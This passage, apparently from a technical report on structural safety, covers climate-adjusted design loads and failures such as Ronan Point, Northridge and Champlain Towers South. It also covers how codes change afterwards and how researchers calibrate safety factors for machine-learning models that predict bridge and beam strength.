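Supporters of a margin argue that using the historical record is also a forecast, because it assumes that nothing will change, and that few climate scientists would defend this forecast. The Copenhagen statement adds that engineers already allow for climate change on individual projects, but inconsistently and in part incompletely. NIST likewise reports large differences between US projects. A common margin in the code would at least treat similar buildings alike. Insurance Portal's *2025 National Model Codes lack of adaptation measures disappoints insurers* reports that an association of Canadian insurers had hoped the new code would include more measures to make homes resilient.

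One reason for caution is that some of the projections are much less certain than others. The Canadian study behind the new design data rates confidence in its projections as high or very high for most temperatures, medium for rainfall, and low or very low for wind pressure and snow load. ClimateData.ca therefore considers the wind and snow projections best suited to exploring how climate change might affect reliability. Yet according to Canadian Contractor, the 2025 code, which serves as a model for law, adopted projected values for wind pressure.

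Canada's practice of adopting only the increases also adds a margin that nobody chose. Suppose wind isn't changing and the projections are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 15%. Projections that are too high would enter the code, while the historical value would replace those that are too low. The errors alone would raise the average design load by about 6%. Builders would pay for that extra strength, which might duplicate caution already in the maps.

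The strength of each argument depends on the hazard and the cost of waiting. Sea-level rise has a measured trend, and raising a finished house is expensive, so it makes sense to include a margin from the start. Wind projections are weak, and a large margin on every beam is harder to justify than stronger connections, which are cheap.

Designers can also size each part of a building for the climate expected during that part's life. In ClimateData.ca's example of an apartment building in Toronto, the hot-weather design temperature rises from 31 °C now to 33 °C by mid-century and 35 °C by 2100. The engineer sizes the cooling plant, which lasts 15 to 25 years, for 33 °C and leaves space in the plant room for more equipment. The ducts and pipes will outlast the plant, so the engineer sizes them for 35 °C. This approach works less well for a building's frame, because beams aren't replaced every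 20 years.

### Buildings approved under an old map

A new load map normally applies to new construction and major alterations. The US flood supplement, for example, covers new buildings and "substantial improvements" to existing ones. Canada's 2025 code has a new part on altering existing buildings, but it concerns energy performance rather than wind or snow.

Owners would face large costs if every new hazard map made existing buildings illegal, and many of those buildings are safe enough. The draft European standard for existing structures, SIST's *Eurocode* (2024), notes that a structure that doesn't meet current design standards is "not necessarily unsafe". Measurements can show that it is stronger than its designer assumed.

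An old building also has less time left to experience an extreme load. With 15 years of use remaining, its chance of experiencing a load with a yearly probability of 2% is 26%. If the yearly probability has doubled to 4%, the chance is 46%, still below the 64% for a new building over 50 years at 2%. That comparison may justify not strengthening the building, but the yearly risk to the people inside has still doubled.

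The draft European standard sets out how to assess a structure but leaves national rules and owners to decide what should prompt an assessment. Common reasons are a change of use, a major alteration, visible damage or a recent extreme event. The engineer surveys the building's condition, replaces the original design assumptions with measured values where possible, and recalculates the building's reliability for its remaining years of use. The engineer starts with a simple check and does a more detailed one only if necessary.

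An assessment may find that the building is reliable enough today but won't remain so for its whole intended life. This part of the draft is meant to cover deterioration, but rising loads could lead to the same finding. The owner could then strengthen the building, restrict its use or plan to retire it early. A new map rarely triggers an assessment by itself, so many owners will never learn that they have this choice.

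## What failures reveal and how codes are revised

The methods described so far assume that the engineer applied the code correctly and the contractor built what the drawings showed, but often one of them did not. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error, which partial safety factors do not cover.

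Extra strength gives some protection against mistakes, but less than it gives against ordinary scatter. For example, beams with a β of 3.0 have a 1 in 740 chance of failure. If they have the same scatter as the steel beam worked through earlier, and a mistake halves the strength of one beam in every hundred, just over half of the weakened beams fail and account for most of the failures.

| Protection (invented example) | Chance that a beam fails | Share of failures due to mistakes |
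|---|---|---|
| None beyond the normal safety factors | 1 in 150 | 79% |
| Every beam an eighth stronger | 1 in 300 | 94% |
| A check that catches four mistakes in five | 1 in 420 | 43% |

The check prevents more failures than the extra strength does, and it uses no extra steel. Ren and colleagues quote an older judgement that safety factors are "essentially ineffective" against most failures of this kind. That is a little too strong, since the extra eighth of strength halves the failures here, but safety factors give no protection against some mistakes, because those mistakes create a limit state that nobody calculated.

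In 2003, for example, five balconies fell from a new apartment building in Maastricht, killing two people. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, trace the collapse to a small concrete ridge under a column. The designers had moved the column towards the edge of the slab for appearance, and somebody later thinned the lowest slab to save money. The ridge broke, and the balconies above it lost their support. A court fined the engineer of record €22,500 for not checking the ridge properly and not investigating cracks that appeared during construction. Larger safety factors on the balcony slabs would not have strengthened the ridge.

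Ren and colleagues distrust the 60% to 90% figure for a different reason. Construction investigators tend to stop once they find a "design error" or a "construction error", and seldom ask why a competent person made it. The cause may be a tight schedule or a budget with no money for checking, and the next project will have the same problem if nobody changes that.

### Counting failures

The share of failures blamed on each cause also depends on who collects the cases. Terwel and colleagues compare three Dutch databases with 741 cases in total.

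| | Newspaper reports | Confidential reports | Arbitration awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 401 | 189 | 151 |
| Main cause arose in design | 15% | 61% | 26% |
| Main cause arose in construction | 30% | 31% | 30% |

The design share varies fourfold across the three sources, while the construction share hardly varies. Local building-control officers sent in nearly 70% of the confidential reports, and they often catch errors on the drawings before construction starts. In 84% of those cases there was no damage. Journalists hear about buildings when they collapse, and about half of the newspaper cases were partial or complete collapses. None of the three sources is a random sample, so they can't give a national error rate. But acts of nature and other causes outside anyone's control, which are most like the bad luck safety factors are designed for, made up no more than 17% of the newspaper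 cases.

*Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings* reports that calculated failure probabilities are higher on average than observed collapse rates, though the spread is wide and some developing countries have worryingly high rates. The calculations leave out both human error and hidden reserves of strength. These omissions partly cancel, but nobody has measured by how much, so the comparison does not show that the calculations are cautious.

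For bridges, by contrast, the observed failure rate is higher than the target. Aspire (2008), a magazine for concrete bridge engineers, gives the target in the US bridge code as a β of 3.5, or 2 failures in 10,000 for a single member. Floods and other hydraulic causes, such as water washing the soil from under a foundation, bring down about 1.5 of every 10,000 US bridges each year. Over a 75-year design life that adds up to about 1.1%, more than 50 times the member target. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the target describes a girder under traffic, but 2 in 10,000 greatly understates the chance of losing the whole bridge.

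### Checking, ductility and other load paths

Engineers therefore rely on protections that do not depend on a correct calculation. Structure, a trade magazine for structural engineers, lists peer review, cross-checking, enough staff and reasonable schedules among the organisational protections. Terwel and colleagues cite a 1976 study of 800 failures from insurers' files, which concluded that effective control could have prevented many of them. The checker has to work independently, because someone who only repeats the designer's arithmetic will also repeat any wrong assumption about how the load reaches the ground.

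Inspection catches problems that develop after a structure is built. On 15 December 1967 the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in rush-hour traffic, killing 46 people. Its deck hung from chains with only two steel bars in each link, and when one bar cracked, the whole bridge fell. The United States had no national bridge inspection programme at the time. Congress then ordered one, and its standards took effect in April 1971.

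The bridge also lacked ductility and an alternative load path, two protections that designers can build in. Ductility is the ability to stretch or bend a long way without losing strength. A ductile beam sags visibly before it breaks and passes load to its neighbours as it softens, which is why Aspire puts the risk to a whole bridge with several ductile girders well below 2 in 10,000. An alternative load path is a second route for load to reach the ground if a member fails.

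Providing alternative load paths by strength alone is expensive. Suppose a beam runs across three columns 20 feet apart and the middle one is destroyed. The beam now has to span 40 feet, and by the earlier formula wL²/8, doubling a simple span quadruples the moment at its middle. ASCE 7 lets engineers check a damaged building for a smaller load, 1.2 times the dead load plus half the live load, because people will soon leave and repairs will follow. For the AISC example beam, this reduces the load from 1.74 to 0.92 kips per foot, but the moment is still about twice what the beam was designed for. Engineers make up the difference with continuous steel, which lets a sagging floor hang between the surviving columns.

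### Ronan Point

British engineers learned the value of a second load path on 16 May 1968, when a corner of Ronan Point collapsed. The 22-storey block of flats in east London had been open for about two months. A tenant on the 18th floor lit a match and ignited gas that had leaked from a faulty connection to the cooker. The explosion pushed out the load-bearing wall panels at the corner of the flat. The floors above lost their support and fell, and their weight brought down the corner of the building below. Four people died.

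Factory-made concrete panels formed both the walls and the floors, and builders had stacked them with little steel across the joints. That November, a public inquiry led by the barrister Hugh Griffiths found that the explosion was not exceptionally violent and that the block complied with the regulations in force, which did not cover this kind of collapse. A high wind or a fire might also have caused such a collapse. Engineers call this disproportionate collapse because the damage is out of proportion to its cause.

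The government wrote to councils in the same month, asking them to appraise their existing panel blocks and strengthen them where necessary. New building regulations followed in April 1970. In a building of five or more storeys, the designer had to show that removing any one load-bearing member would cause only limited local damage. Where that was impossible, the member had to withstand a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch from any direction. That equals 720 pounds per square foot, or 60 times the average floor load in the office surveys mentioned earlier.

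The first option was a new kind of rule. A designer who follows it does not need to know what destroys the wall or how likely that is, so it also protects against causes that nobody thought of, including mistakes. The second option is closer to an ordinary load rule, and the inquiry's evidence about one gas explosion largely determined its figure.

### Northridge

The earthquake that struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994 exposed a flaw in a steel beam-to-column connection that the code had approved outright. The connection was used in steel moment frames, which resist sideways shaking through the stiffness of their connections, without walls or diagonal braces. Welders usually attached the beam's top and bottom flanges directly to the column, and a bolted plate connected the web between the flanges to the column. Engineers expected the beam to yield next to the column and absorb the earthquake's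 energy while the welds held.

Their confidence came largely from tests at Berkeley around 1970 on beams 18 and 24 inches deep. As with the shear formula, practice then moved beyond the tests. By the 1990s designers were using the joint on beams 36 inches deep, and with fewer joints in each building, so each one mattered more. In December 1993, a month before the earthquake, the Texas researchers Engelhardt and Husain published new tests of the joint on beams in the same 18-to-24-inch range. The results were very uneven, and the researchers questioned whether the joint was reliable.

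None of these frames collapsed in the earthquake, and at first they seemed to have done well. Over the following weeks and months, inspectors stripped fireproofing from joints and found fractures in buildings that often showed little other damage. They eventually found broken connections in more than 100 buildings, which ranged from one to 26 storeys. Some of these buildings stood where the shaking had been only moderate.

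Several causes worked together. The common weld metal was brittle. Welders left a steel backing bar in place under each weld, which created a notch where a crack could start. They also had to interrupt the bottom weld at the beam's web, which made defects likely there. Finally, the beams were stronger than specified. This bias is safe for the beam itself, as in the earlier calculations, but it was unsafe for the joint because the beam could load its welds more heavily before it yielded.

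The response came in stages:

- In September 1994, eight months after the earthquake, the body that published the Uniform Building Code used across the western states withdrew the approved detail by emergency amendment. Engineers now had to show by test or calculation that a joint could deform enough.
- In August 1995 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published interim guidelines for inspecting, repairing and designing these frames. They came from SAC, a joint venture of California's structural engineers, a non-profit research council and a group of universities.
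- In 2000 FEMA published SAC's final recommendations. FEMA 350 covered new buildings, and three companion volumes dealt with existing buildings, damaged buildings and the quality of the work. SAC's programme had cost about $12 million and included on the order of a hundred tests of full-size joints.
- In 2005 AISC issued a standard for prequalified connections, whose first edition approved only two families of joint.

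Engineers may use a prequalified connection without testing it themselves, provided they stay within the range that earlier tests support. In one approved type, the reduced beam section, the fabricator cuts a shallow curve out of each beam flange a short distance from the column, so that the beam yields at the cut and not at the weld. The standard limits this joint to beams up to about 36 inches deep, with flanges no thicker than 1¾ inches. In the most ductile class of frame, the clear span must also be at least seven times the depth, or 21 feet for a 36-inch beam, because yielding in a shorter beam would be more concentrated than in the tests.

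To qualify, a joint must go through cycles of increasing movement in a laboratory and still carry at least 80% of the beam's full plastic strength at a sideways drift of 4% of the storey height, about 6 inches in a 13-foot storey. An engineer who wants to go outside the approved range must commission or find at least two suitable tests. The tested beam must be at least 90% as deep as the real one and at least 75% as heavy per foot. A test on a 36-inch beam therefore supports beams up to 40 inches deep. Under the same rule, the early Berkeley tests on 24-inch beams would have supported beams only up to about 27 inches deep.

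A safety factor lets engineers use a formula everywhere and adds a margin for its average error, whereas prequalification doesn't let them use a design until someone has tested it. Prequalification works only if the tested range covers the variables that matter. Before 1994 hardly anyone thought weld toughness mattered, so a rule based only on beam depth would have missed part of the problem. The current rules also specify the toughness of the weld metal and require the backing bar at the bottom flange to be removed.

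### Champlain Towers South

The code was wrong at Northridge, but the designers of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey condominium in Surfside, Florida, had mostly failed to follow the code. Part of the building fell on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST's technical findings (2026) trace the collapse to the pool deck, a concrete slab resting directly on columns above the garage.

The slab broke around the top of one column in early June and around the top of a second in mid-June. In this type of failure, called punching shear, the column in effect punches through the slab. The surrounding slab held up the damaged areas for a while. People noticed a jammed gate, a cracked planter and water pouring down a column. *NIST Releases Technical Findings on What Caused the 2021 Partial Collapse* (2026), a post on ASCE's online forum, points out that it takes technical training to recognise such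 things as signs of structural failure.

The deck had too little margin from the day it opened. A design firm that rechecked the original drawings found places with less than half the strength that the code of the time required (NIST, 2026). The builders weakened the slab further by placing the top steel about 2 inches below the surface instead of ¾ inch, which takes roughly 15% off the effective depth of such a slab. They also spaced the bars near the columns 20% to 40% too far apart. At one column, where four bars should have crossed in each direction, investigators found two. Later owners added weight, including new paving over a bed of sand during repairs in 1996 and 1997.

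NIST found no sudden trigger, and it ruled out sinkholes, a roofing project and vibration from construction next door. It concluded that corrosion of the steel most likely used up the last of the margin. Design and construction, rather than corrosion, account for most of the missing strength. NIST also blames "some limitations" in the codes of the time. The investigators had university engineers build eight full-size copies of the slab connections, some with deliberately corroded steel, and load them until they broke.

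The second stage caused the deaths. As the deck fell, it tore concrete out of two joints at the base of the tower, and several minutes later the columns above them dropped. The laboratory reproduced this too, by putting 650,000 pounds on a copy of the joint and breaking off the piece of deck, and the joint lost its strength. The collapse spread from there through the middle of the tower, which pulled the eastern part over. The western part survived because a concrete wall protected some of it and, elsewhere, the floor slabs snapped before they could drag down the next row of columns.

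The lesson of Ronan Point was to tie a building together so that load has another path, but ties can also pull down sound parts, as they did on the eastern side of Champlain Towers South. A designer of a large building may want strong ties within each section and a deliberate break between sections. In 1989, the US concrete code first required steel through the bottom of the slab at each column, to catch a slab that has punched through. That was 21 years after the Ronan Point collapse and eight years after Champlain Towers South was finished.

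NIST has not yet issued its recommendations. *Summary of the Champlain Towers South NCST Investigation Progress* (Mitrani-Reiser and Bell, 2025) lists possible subjects, including special inspection during construction, code enforcement, record-keeping and periodic recertification of old buildings. In June 2026 the Miami Herald reported that draft and final reports, with recommendations for building codes and condominium associations, were still to come.

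BTW Media reports that Florida created milestone inspections and required owners to build up repair reserves in 2022, and has since revised both rules. The original law came eleven months after the collapse and four years before NIST's findings, when poor maintenance seemed the obvious cause. It should catch corrosion and leaks, but an inspector who walks through a garage cannot see that the steel is an inch too low or that the designer made a mistake 40 years ago. Those faults took away most of the margin. A law that followed the findings more closely would also require recalculating the strength of old flat slabs.

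### From a finding to a rule

NIST's investigators work under the National Construction Safety Team Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the World Trade Center collapses. They can enter a site, take evidence and compel people to testify. They cannot rule on who was at fault, and nobody may use their report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Congress separated investigating a failure from assigning fault so that engineers could speak more freely about their mistakes, although lawyers usually pursue the same people at the same time. NIST cannot change a code. It publishes a draft report for public comment, then a final report, and then has to persuade the code committees.

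Confidential reporting is meant to find faults before they cause a collapse. Britain has run such a system, CROSS, since 2005. Engineers report errors and near misses, staff remove the names, and experts publish the lessons. The Dutch system in the table above follows the same model but captures only a small share of mistakes. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands, so the Dutch system's 189 reports amount to less than 1% of one year's total. Funding is also a problem. An American database of failures founded in Maryland closed after some years for lack of money, and by 2013 the Dutch system had not published a report for two years.

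A finding then goes to the committees described at the start of this report. American standards bodies that follow the national consensus rules must balance the interests represented on a committee and respond to every objection, which protects against hasty rules but takes time.

| Failure | First official response | Lasting rule | Time to lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bridge, December 1967 | Congressional hearings | National inspection standards, April 1971 | 3 years 4 months |
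| Ronan Point, May 1968 | Appraisal of existing blocks, November 1968 | Building regulations, April 1970 | 1 year 11 months |
| Northridge, January 1994 | Detail withdrawn, September 1994 | FEMA 350 in 2000, AISC standard in 2005 | 6 to 12 years |
| Joplin tornado, May 2011 | NIST investigation | Tornado loads in ASCE 7-22, December 2021 | 10 years 7 months |
| Champlain Towers South, June 2021 | Florida inspection law, May 2022 | No design rule yet from NIST's findings | Over 5 years so far |

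After the Northridge earthquake, it took months to withdraw a bad detail and years to find a good replacement. A committee can withdraw a detail as soon as it knows that something is wrong, even if it doesn't understand why. Revising the code for the size effect took 35 years, much longer than the slowest case in the table, with no dramatic collapse to draw attention to the problem.

### Slow adoption, industry influence and old buildings

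Even a published rule may take years to reach practice. The agenda for NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee (NCSTAC) Meeting* (2026) still included progress on the recommendations from the Joplin tornado, more than 15 years after it struck. Investigations also take a long time, with earlier ones by NIST lasting between two and a half and six years, according to the Miami Herald. Some of that time is useful. In June 2025, NIST's investigators still listed a failed tower column among the likelier starting points at Surfside, but they had changed their minds by September because of laboratory tests.

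Committees also include people with money at stake. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that a private agreement had guaranteed the US home builders' association four of the eleven votes on two committees that help write the model code for houses. Builders know what a rule costs and whether a crew can follow it on site, so excluding them would produce worse rules. But a building's future occupants rarely have a representative at the meetings. In his NIST history, Ellingwood credits the success of the 1980 load factors partly to a host organization that engineers did not associate with any one material or trade. He worked there at the time, but his point is reasonable because the steel and concrete industries compete, and each had reason to distrust factors written by the other.

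Rules written after a disaster also tend to be tailored to that disaster. The British rule of 1970 applied only to buildings of five or more storeys because the collapse had happened in a tall block, though a gas explosion can also wreck a four-storey building. England and Wales extended protection against disproportionate collapse to lower buildings only in 2004. The natural disasters of the late 1960s and 1970s led to a broader reform. Ellingwood recalls that investigations of earthquakes, hurricanes and the 1978 collapse of a snow-laden arena roof in Hartford exposed weaknesses across the codes of the time and strengthened the case for dealing with loads systematically instead of revising one rule after each event.

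The most serious criticism concerns existing buildings. When Newham council took Ronan Point apart in 1986, engineers found badly filled joints between the panels, although the council had rebuilt and strengthened the block after the collapse. In 2017, almost half a century after the Ronan Point explosion, engineers found that panel towers on the Ledbury estate in south London still had piped gas and might not withstand an explosion, and the council cut off the supply. Since 2015, Los Angeles has required owners to retrofit many older wooden and concrete buildings, but not steel frames with the pre-1994 joint. A 2017 law in nearby Santa Monica does cover those frames and gives owners 20 years to retrofit them.

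## Safety factors worked out for machine-learning models in structural engineering

Owners of old structures can rarely afford a detailed computer analysis of each one, let alone a load test. Once trained, a machine-learning model can approximate such an analysis at almost no cost, but its predictions contain an extra error. Several researchers have used the design-code procedure to calculate the safety margin that error requires.

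### Load sharing in Nebraska's bridges

Many of Nebraska's rural bridges are near the end of their design lives, and some have signs limiting the weight of trucks. Engineers decide whether a bridge needs a sign by calculating its rating factor. They take the strength left after dead load and divide it by the factored effect of a standard traffic load. A bridge rated below 1 cannot carry the standard load with the required margin.

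The rating depends on how a truck's weight spreads across the parallel steel girders under the deck. The US bridge code's short formulas usually overestimate the largest share that one girder carries. Finite-element analysis gives better values but takes too long to use on every bridge. Garcia (2020), in *Reliability-Calibrated ANN-Based Load and Resistance Factor Load Rating for Steel Girder Bridges*, therefore trained a neural network on data from 174 single-span bridges to predict the results of such analyses. The network uses ten inputs, such as span, girder spacing and deck thickness.

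On bridges kept out of the training data, the network's predictions for bending missed the finite-element results by 3.65% on average. The ratio of the two averaged 1.00, with a V of 0.057. The US bridge code already assumes a V of 0.18 for live load, to cover uncertain truck weights, traffic in neighbouring lanes and the bouncing of vehicles. If the network's errors are independent of these, the combined figure is

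V = √(0.18² + 0.057²) = 0.189

Because the squares of the errors add, a small error contributes very little next to a large one. Garcia then lowered the permitted live load on each bridge in steps of 0.1% until β returned to its value without the network's error. This raised the live-load factor from 1.35 to at most 1.37, and Garcia adopted 1.40. Without any increase, about half the ratings would have been slightly too high. Even with the increase, the ratings for bending were on average 16% higher than those from the code's formulas.

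The low safety factor depends partly on which bridges went into the training set. Garcia chose them to cover the extremes of each input but left out unusual bridges, because including them would have raised the average error and therefore the factor for every bridge. The 0.057 also measures only the gap between the network and the finite-element analysis, not the gap between that analysis and a real bridge.

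A field test gives some idea of that second gap. Researchers attached strain gauges to the girders of a bridge near Yutan, rated 0.85 by the code's formulas, and had a loaded truck driven along painted lines at crawling speed.

| Method | Rating factor |
|---|---|
| Code formulas | 0.85 |
| Neural network, live-load factor of 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Neural network, live-load factor of 1.40 | 0.98 |
| Finite-element program used to train the network | 1.04 |
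| A second finite-element program | 0.96 |
| Load sharing measured in the test | 1.09 |
| Code's own adjustment for load tests | 1.32 or 1.77 |

The network came within 2% of the program it imitates, but the two finite-element programs differ by 8%. If finite-element analysis has a coefficient of variation (V) of 0.08, the combined V for live load is about 0.205, and extrapolating from Garcia's results gives a live-load factor of about 1.41. Rounding up to 1.40 therefore happened to cover most of the finite-element error too, although one bridge is weak evidence for the size of that error.

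The last row is high because the critical girder stretched less than half as much as calculated. The concrete deck was helping the girders carry load, although the bridge's official rating assumed no connection between them. Garcia suspected that they were connected by small welds that had held the formwork during construction. Two girders got no help from the deck, perhaps because their welds had broken, so Garcia thought the code's adjustment might be unsafe. The recommendation was to remove the weight limit and check the bridge's stiffness periodically. The network's adjusted rating of 0.98 would not have justified removing the limit, but it was close enough to 1 to make the test worth doing.

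### A boosting model for steel beams with holes

Cellular beams are steel beams with a row of round holes. The holes save weight and let pipes and ducts pass through, but they also create new ways for the beam to fail. The strip of steel between two holes can buckle or shear, and the thin parts above and below a hole can bend. These failures interact, and simple formulas predict them badly.

In *Probabilistic resistance predictions of laterally restrained cellular steel beams*, Degtyarev, Hicks and colleagues (2024) developed a boosting model to predict the strength of these beams. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The data were 14,094 finite-element simulations, and the ratio of simulated to predicted strength averaged 1.00 with a V of 0.014.

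The researchers treated the simulations as laboratory tests and applied Annex D of the Eurocode and the US equation for φ from the cold-formed steel specification. They also calculated β for every beam with a first-order reliability method and looked for the factors that would raise it to the target.

| Specified yield strength | γM, Annex D | γM, reliability method | φ, US equation | φ, reliability method |
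|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 MPa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 355 MPa | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 460 MPa | 1.04 | 1.27 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| All three | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Degtyarev and colleagues recommend the more cautious of the two overall values for each system, a γM of 1.09 and a φ of 0.87. By their own reliability analysis, these values give too small a margin for the strongest steel. A beam of that grade designed with 1.09 would have about 14% less strength than the analysis requires, while beams of the two weaker grades would have a margin they don't need. Pooling hid the same kind of problem in the old shear formula, where results for shallow members masked those for deep ones.

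They attribute the difference between grades to the steel itself, because mills exceed the specified strength by more in the lower grades. The model probably contributes too, because a decision tree divides its inputs at thresholds and gives a constant prediction between them. The simulations used only three yield strengths (275, 355 and 460 MPa), so the predictions can change with yield strength only at thresholds between 275 and 355 MPa and between 355 and 460 MPa. Steel sold as 275 MPa is usually stronger than that, and once its strength passes the threshold, the model gives the prediction for 355 MPa steel.

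The published numbers fit this explanation. Entering the average properties of real steel instead of the specified ones raised the predicted strength by about 26% for both lower grades, which is close to the 29% or 30% step from one grade to the next. The top grade has no grade above it, and its prediction hardly changed. Variation in its steel and dimensions together produced a V of only 0.001, which is not believable for real beams. The reliability analysis therefore left out the extra strength of top-grade steel that is stronger than specified, so 1.27 may be too high. Annex D's 1.04 may be too low, because it includes almost no allowance for variation in the steel. Simulating more yield strengths, including some above 460 MPa, would settle the question.

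### Testing the price

The V of 0.014 also leaves out most of the ways in which a prediction could differ from a real beam. It covers the whole dataset, including the 80% of cases that the developers used for training. That probably matters little here, since they found no sign of overfitting when they compared training and test results. The error of the simulations is a larger omission.

Degtyarev and colleagues checked their simulations against ten laboratory tests and found good agreement, with an average ratio of 0.99 and a V of 0.022. But the tested beams were smaller than the simulated ones and carried concentrated loads, whereas the model is for loads spread evenly along the beam. The model also covers two kinds of shear failure, across the whole beam at a hole and through the strip between two holes, but none of the tested beams failed in either way.

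The published calculation uses a VP of 0.014, well below the US specification's minimum of 0.065. The table shows the same calculation with larger errors, using the case that produced 0.87, in which the live load is twice the dead load.

| Assumed model error | VP | φ |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.014 | 0.87 |
| The specification's minimum | 0.065 | 0.84 |
| The same minimum, counting only the ten physical tests | 0.065 | 0.82 |
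| Moderate error | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Large error | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The third row applies the small-sample correction for ten tests and their average ratio of 0.99. That correction has no effect in the published calculation, because the calculation counts thousands of simulations as separate tests.

Raising VP to 0.10, seven times the published value, lowers φ by only 7%, because the steel and the loads contribute most of the scatter. For this model, even badly underestimating the scatter therefore does little harm. A bias is more dangerous because φ falls in direct proportion to it. If real beams sheared at 85% of their simulated strength, φ would have to drop from 0.87 to 0.74, and running more simulations would never reveal the problem.

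### Accuracy on new data

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of their own database. If the database contains groups of similar specimens, near copies of many test cases remain in the training data. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) reports much lower error on such cases. The average error was 0.76% on the three of 121 test cases that the developers flagged as very close to training cases, and 10.21% on the eight most isolated cases.

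In *Beyond development*, Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test on 3,512 simulations of thin steel channels with slotted webs. These simulations used only nine combinations of steel thickness and slot length, the two inputs that matter most. The researchers first held back cases at random, then whole combinations.

| Model | Typical error, random cases | Typical error, new combinations |
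|---|---|---|
| Random forest, standard settings | 11,927 | 27,240 |
| Random forest, tuned | 5,591 | 37,320 |
| Linear model of the two main inputs | 20,356 | 24,106 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Tuning it halved its error in the ordinary test but made the error much larger in the harder one, where the simple linear model did best. Some of the new combinations lay in the middle of the tested range, so a rule that only limits each input to its tested minimum and maximum would have allowed them. The cellular-beam model also comes from a grid of simulations, and its online version applies this rule.

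In 2026, studies of material strength found similar losses. They measure accuracy by R², the share of the variation in strength that a model explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

In *SteelAgent*, Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026) predicted the tensile strength of steel from its composition and heat treatment. One boosting model had an R² of 0.86 on random cases, 0.11 on families of steel absent from the training data and 0.17 on data from new sources. They also trained three models on a larger compiled database and tested them on 60 laboratory measurements, where R² ranged from −3.4 to −5.3. Adding metallurgical quantities to the inputs raised R² on new families by 0.25 for one model and lowered it by 0.14 for another, so building in some physics does not guarantee improvement.

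Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal (2026), in *Machine Learning for Alkali-Activated Concrete*, used 963 concrete mixes from 86 publications. Their best model had an R² of 0.80 on random mixes. When they held back one publication at a time, the median R² fell to −0.33, and R² was negative for 49 of 85 publications. R² is a severe measure here because strengths within one publication may vary little, so even a modest error can exceed the variation. Still, for most publications, the model predicted strength less accurately than the publication's own average strength would have.

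Models of whole members have lost less accuracy, at least in two studies. *Evaluating the Generalization Capability of XGBoost Model in Predicting Shear Strength* gives an R² of 0.96 for deep concrete beams in the model's own database of 1,177 specimens and 0.83 for 151 specimens from outside it. The unexplained share of the variance rises from 4% to 17%, so the typical error about doubles if strengths vary equally in both sets. In the cellular-beam calculation, doubling VP from 0.10 to 0.20 would lower φ from 0.81 to 0.68, so a committee that set φ from the model's own database alone would allow nearly a fifth too much strength.

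The second study, *Shear capacity prediction and reliability analysis*, concerns concrete beams with corroded steel. Its model had an R² of 0.96 on artificial data and 0.85 on real data. The study derives an overall safety factor of 1.10 for a β of 3.8. That factor looks low because, by the short European formula used earlier, it covers a total V of only about 0.03 if predictions are right on average, while the best formula for uncorroded slabs had a V of 0.19. The factor could be adequate if designers also enter cautious values for the concrete and steel, but it alone can't cover the model's error.

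Using a single factor also means assuming that the error is about the same everywhere. Tootchi and Du (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, point out that a learned substitute for a simulation is accurate near its training cases and less accurate further away. They calculate the failure probability for several possible values of the model's error and average the results. For example, suppose the average safety margin is three times the scatter from loads and materials, so β is 3.0 and the failure probability is 1 in 740. If the model's error at a given point is half as large as that scatter, β falls to 2.7 and the probability rises to about 1 in 270.

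### The case for learned models

The alternative to a learned model is often a poor formula. Degtyarev and colleagues compared their model with existing rules for cellular beams, using only the beams that each rule covers.

| Simulated ÷ predicted strength | Average | V | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting model | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| US design guide | 1.58 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 2.77 |
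| Draft European standard, main rules | 1.37 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 16.62 |
| British design guide | 1.66 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 16.57 |

The comparison favours the boosting model, because simulations supplied both its training data and the strengths it was tested against. But that advantage can't explain why the rules underestimate the strength of some beams by a factor of 16. With the US guide's φ of 0.90, designers may use about 57% of the average simulated strength. With the boosting model they could use 81%, even at a lower φ of 0.81 to allow for a VP of 0.10, which is over 40% more strength from the same steel. The draft European rules are also unsafe for some beams, which had only 70% of the predicted strength in simulation. Degtyarev and colleagues cite a separate study in which the European and British rules fell short of the Eurocode's reliability target.

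Naser (2025), in *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models*, adds that engineers apply a double standard. They distrust learned models but trust code formulas, many of which are also curves fitted to data, with coefficients that have no physical meaning. Naser grants that the formulas have decades of use behind them and known limits, and that an engineer can trace how each input affects the answer. Symbolic regression, a kind of machine learning that searches for a short equation instead of building hundreds of decision trees, is one way to keep that traceability.

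The old US formula for shear in concrete was readable but still unsafe for deep members. Because it was readable, its critics could see exactly what it left out, whereas even the developers of a learned model may not know what their model leaves out.

Esteghamati and colleagues demonstrate this with 164 tests of how much sideways movement concrete walls could withstand. Two random forests that shared only one of their four inputs reached nearly the same accuracy on test cases, so accuracy could not show which inputs mattered. When a random forest was compared with another type of model, one predicted that extra steel ties at the edges of a wall increase the movement it can withstand, and the other predicted that they reduce it. A committee could not approve both models, and could not use their accuracy to decide which to reject.

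When the researchers removed an important input, the shear stress on the wall, but kept every other variable, R² on test cases fell by nearly a quarter. Reducing the model to its most important remaining inputs recovered little of the loss. More data of the same kind would not help either if the missing variable takes different values in the structures that engineers later design.

### Acceptance by code bodies

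None of these studies reports that a code body has accepted a learned model in place of a formula. Garcia developed the bridge network for Nebraska's transport department, which manages bridges but does not write the national code. Degtyarev and colleagues propose their model for choosing beam sizes in preliminary design and for studying what affects strength.

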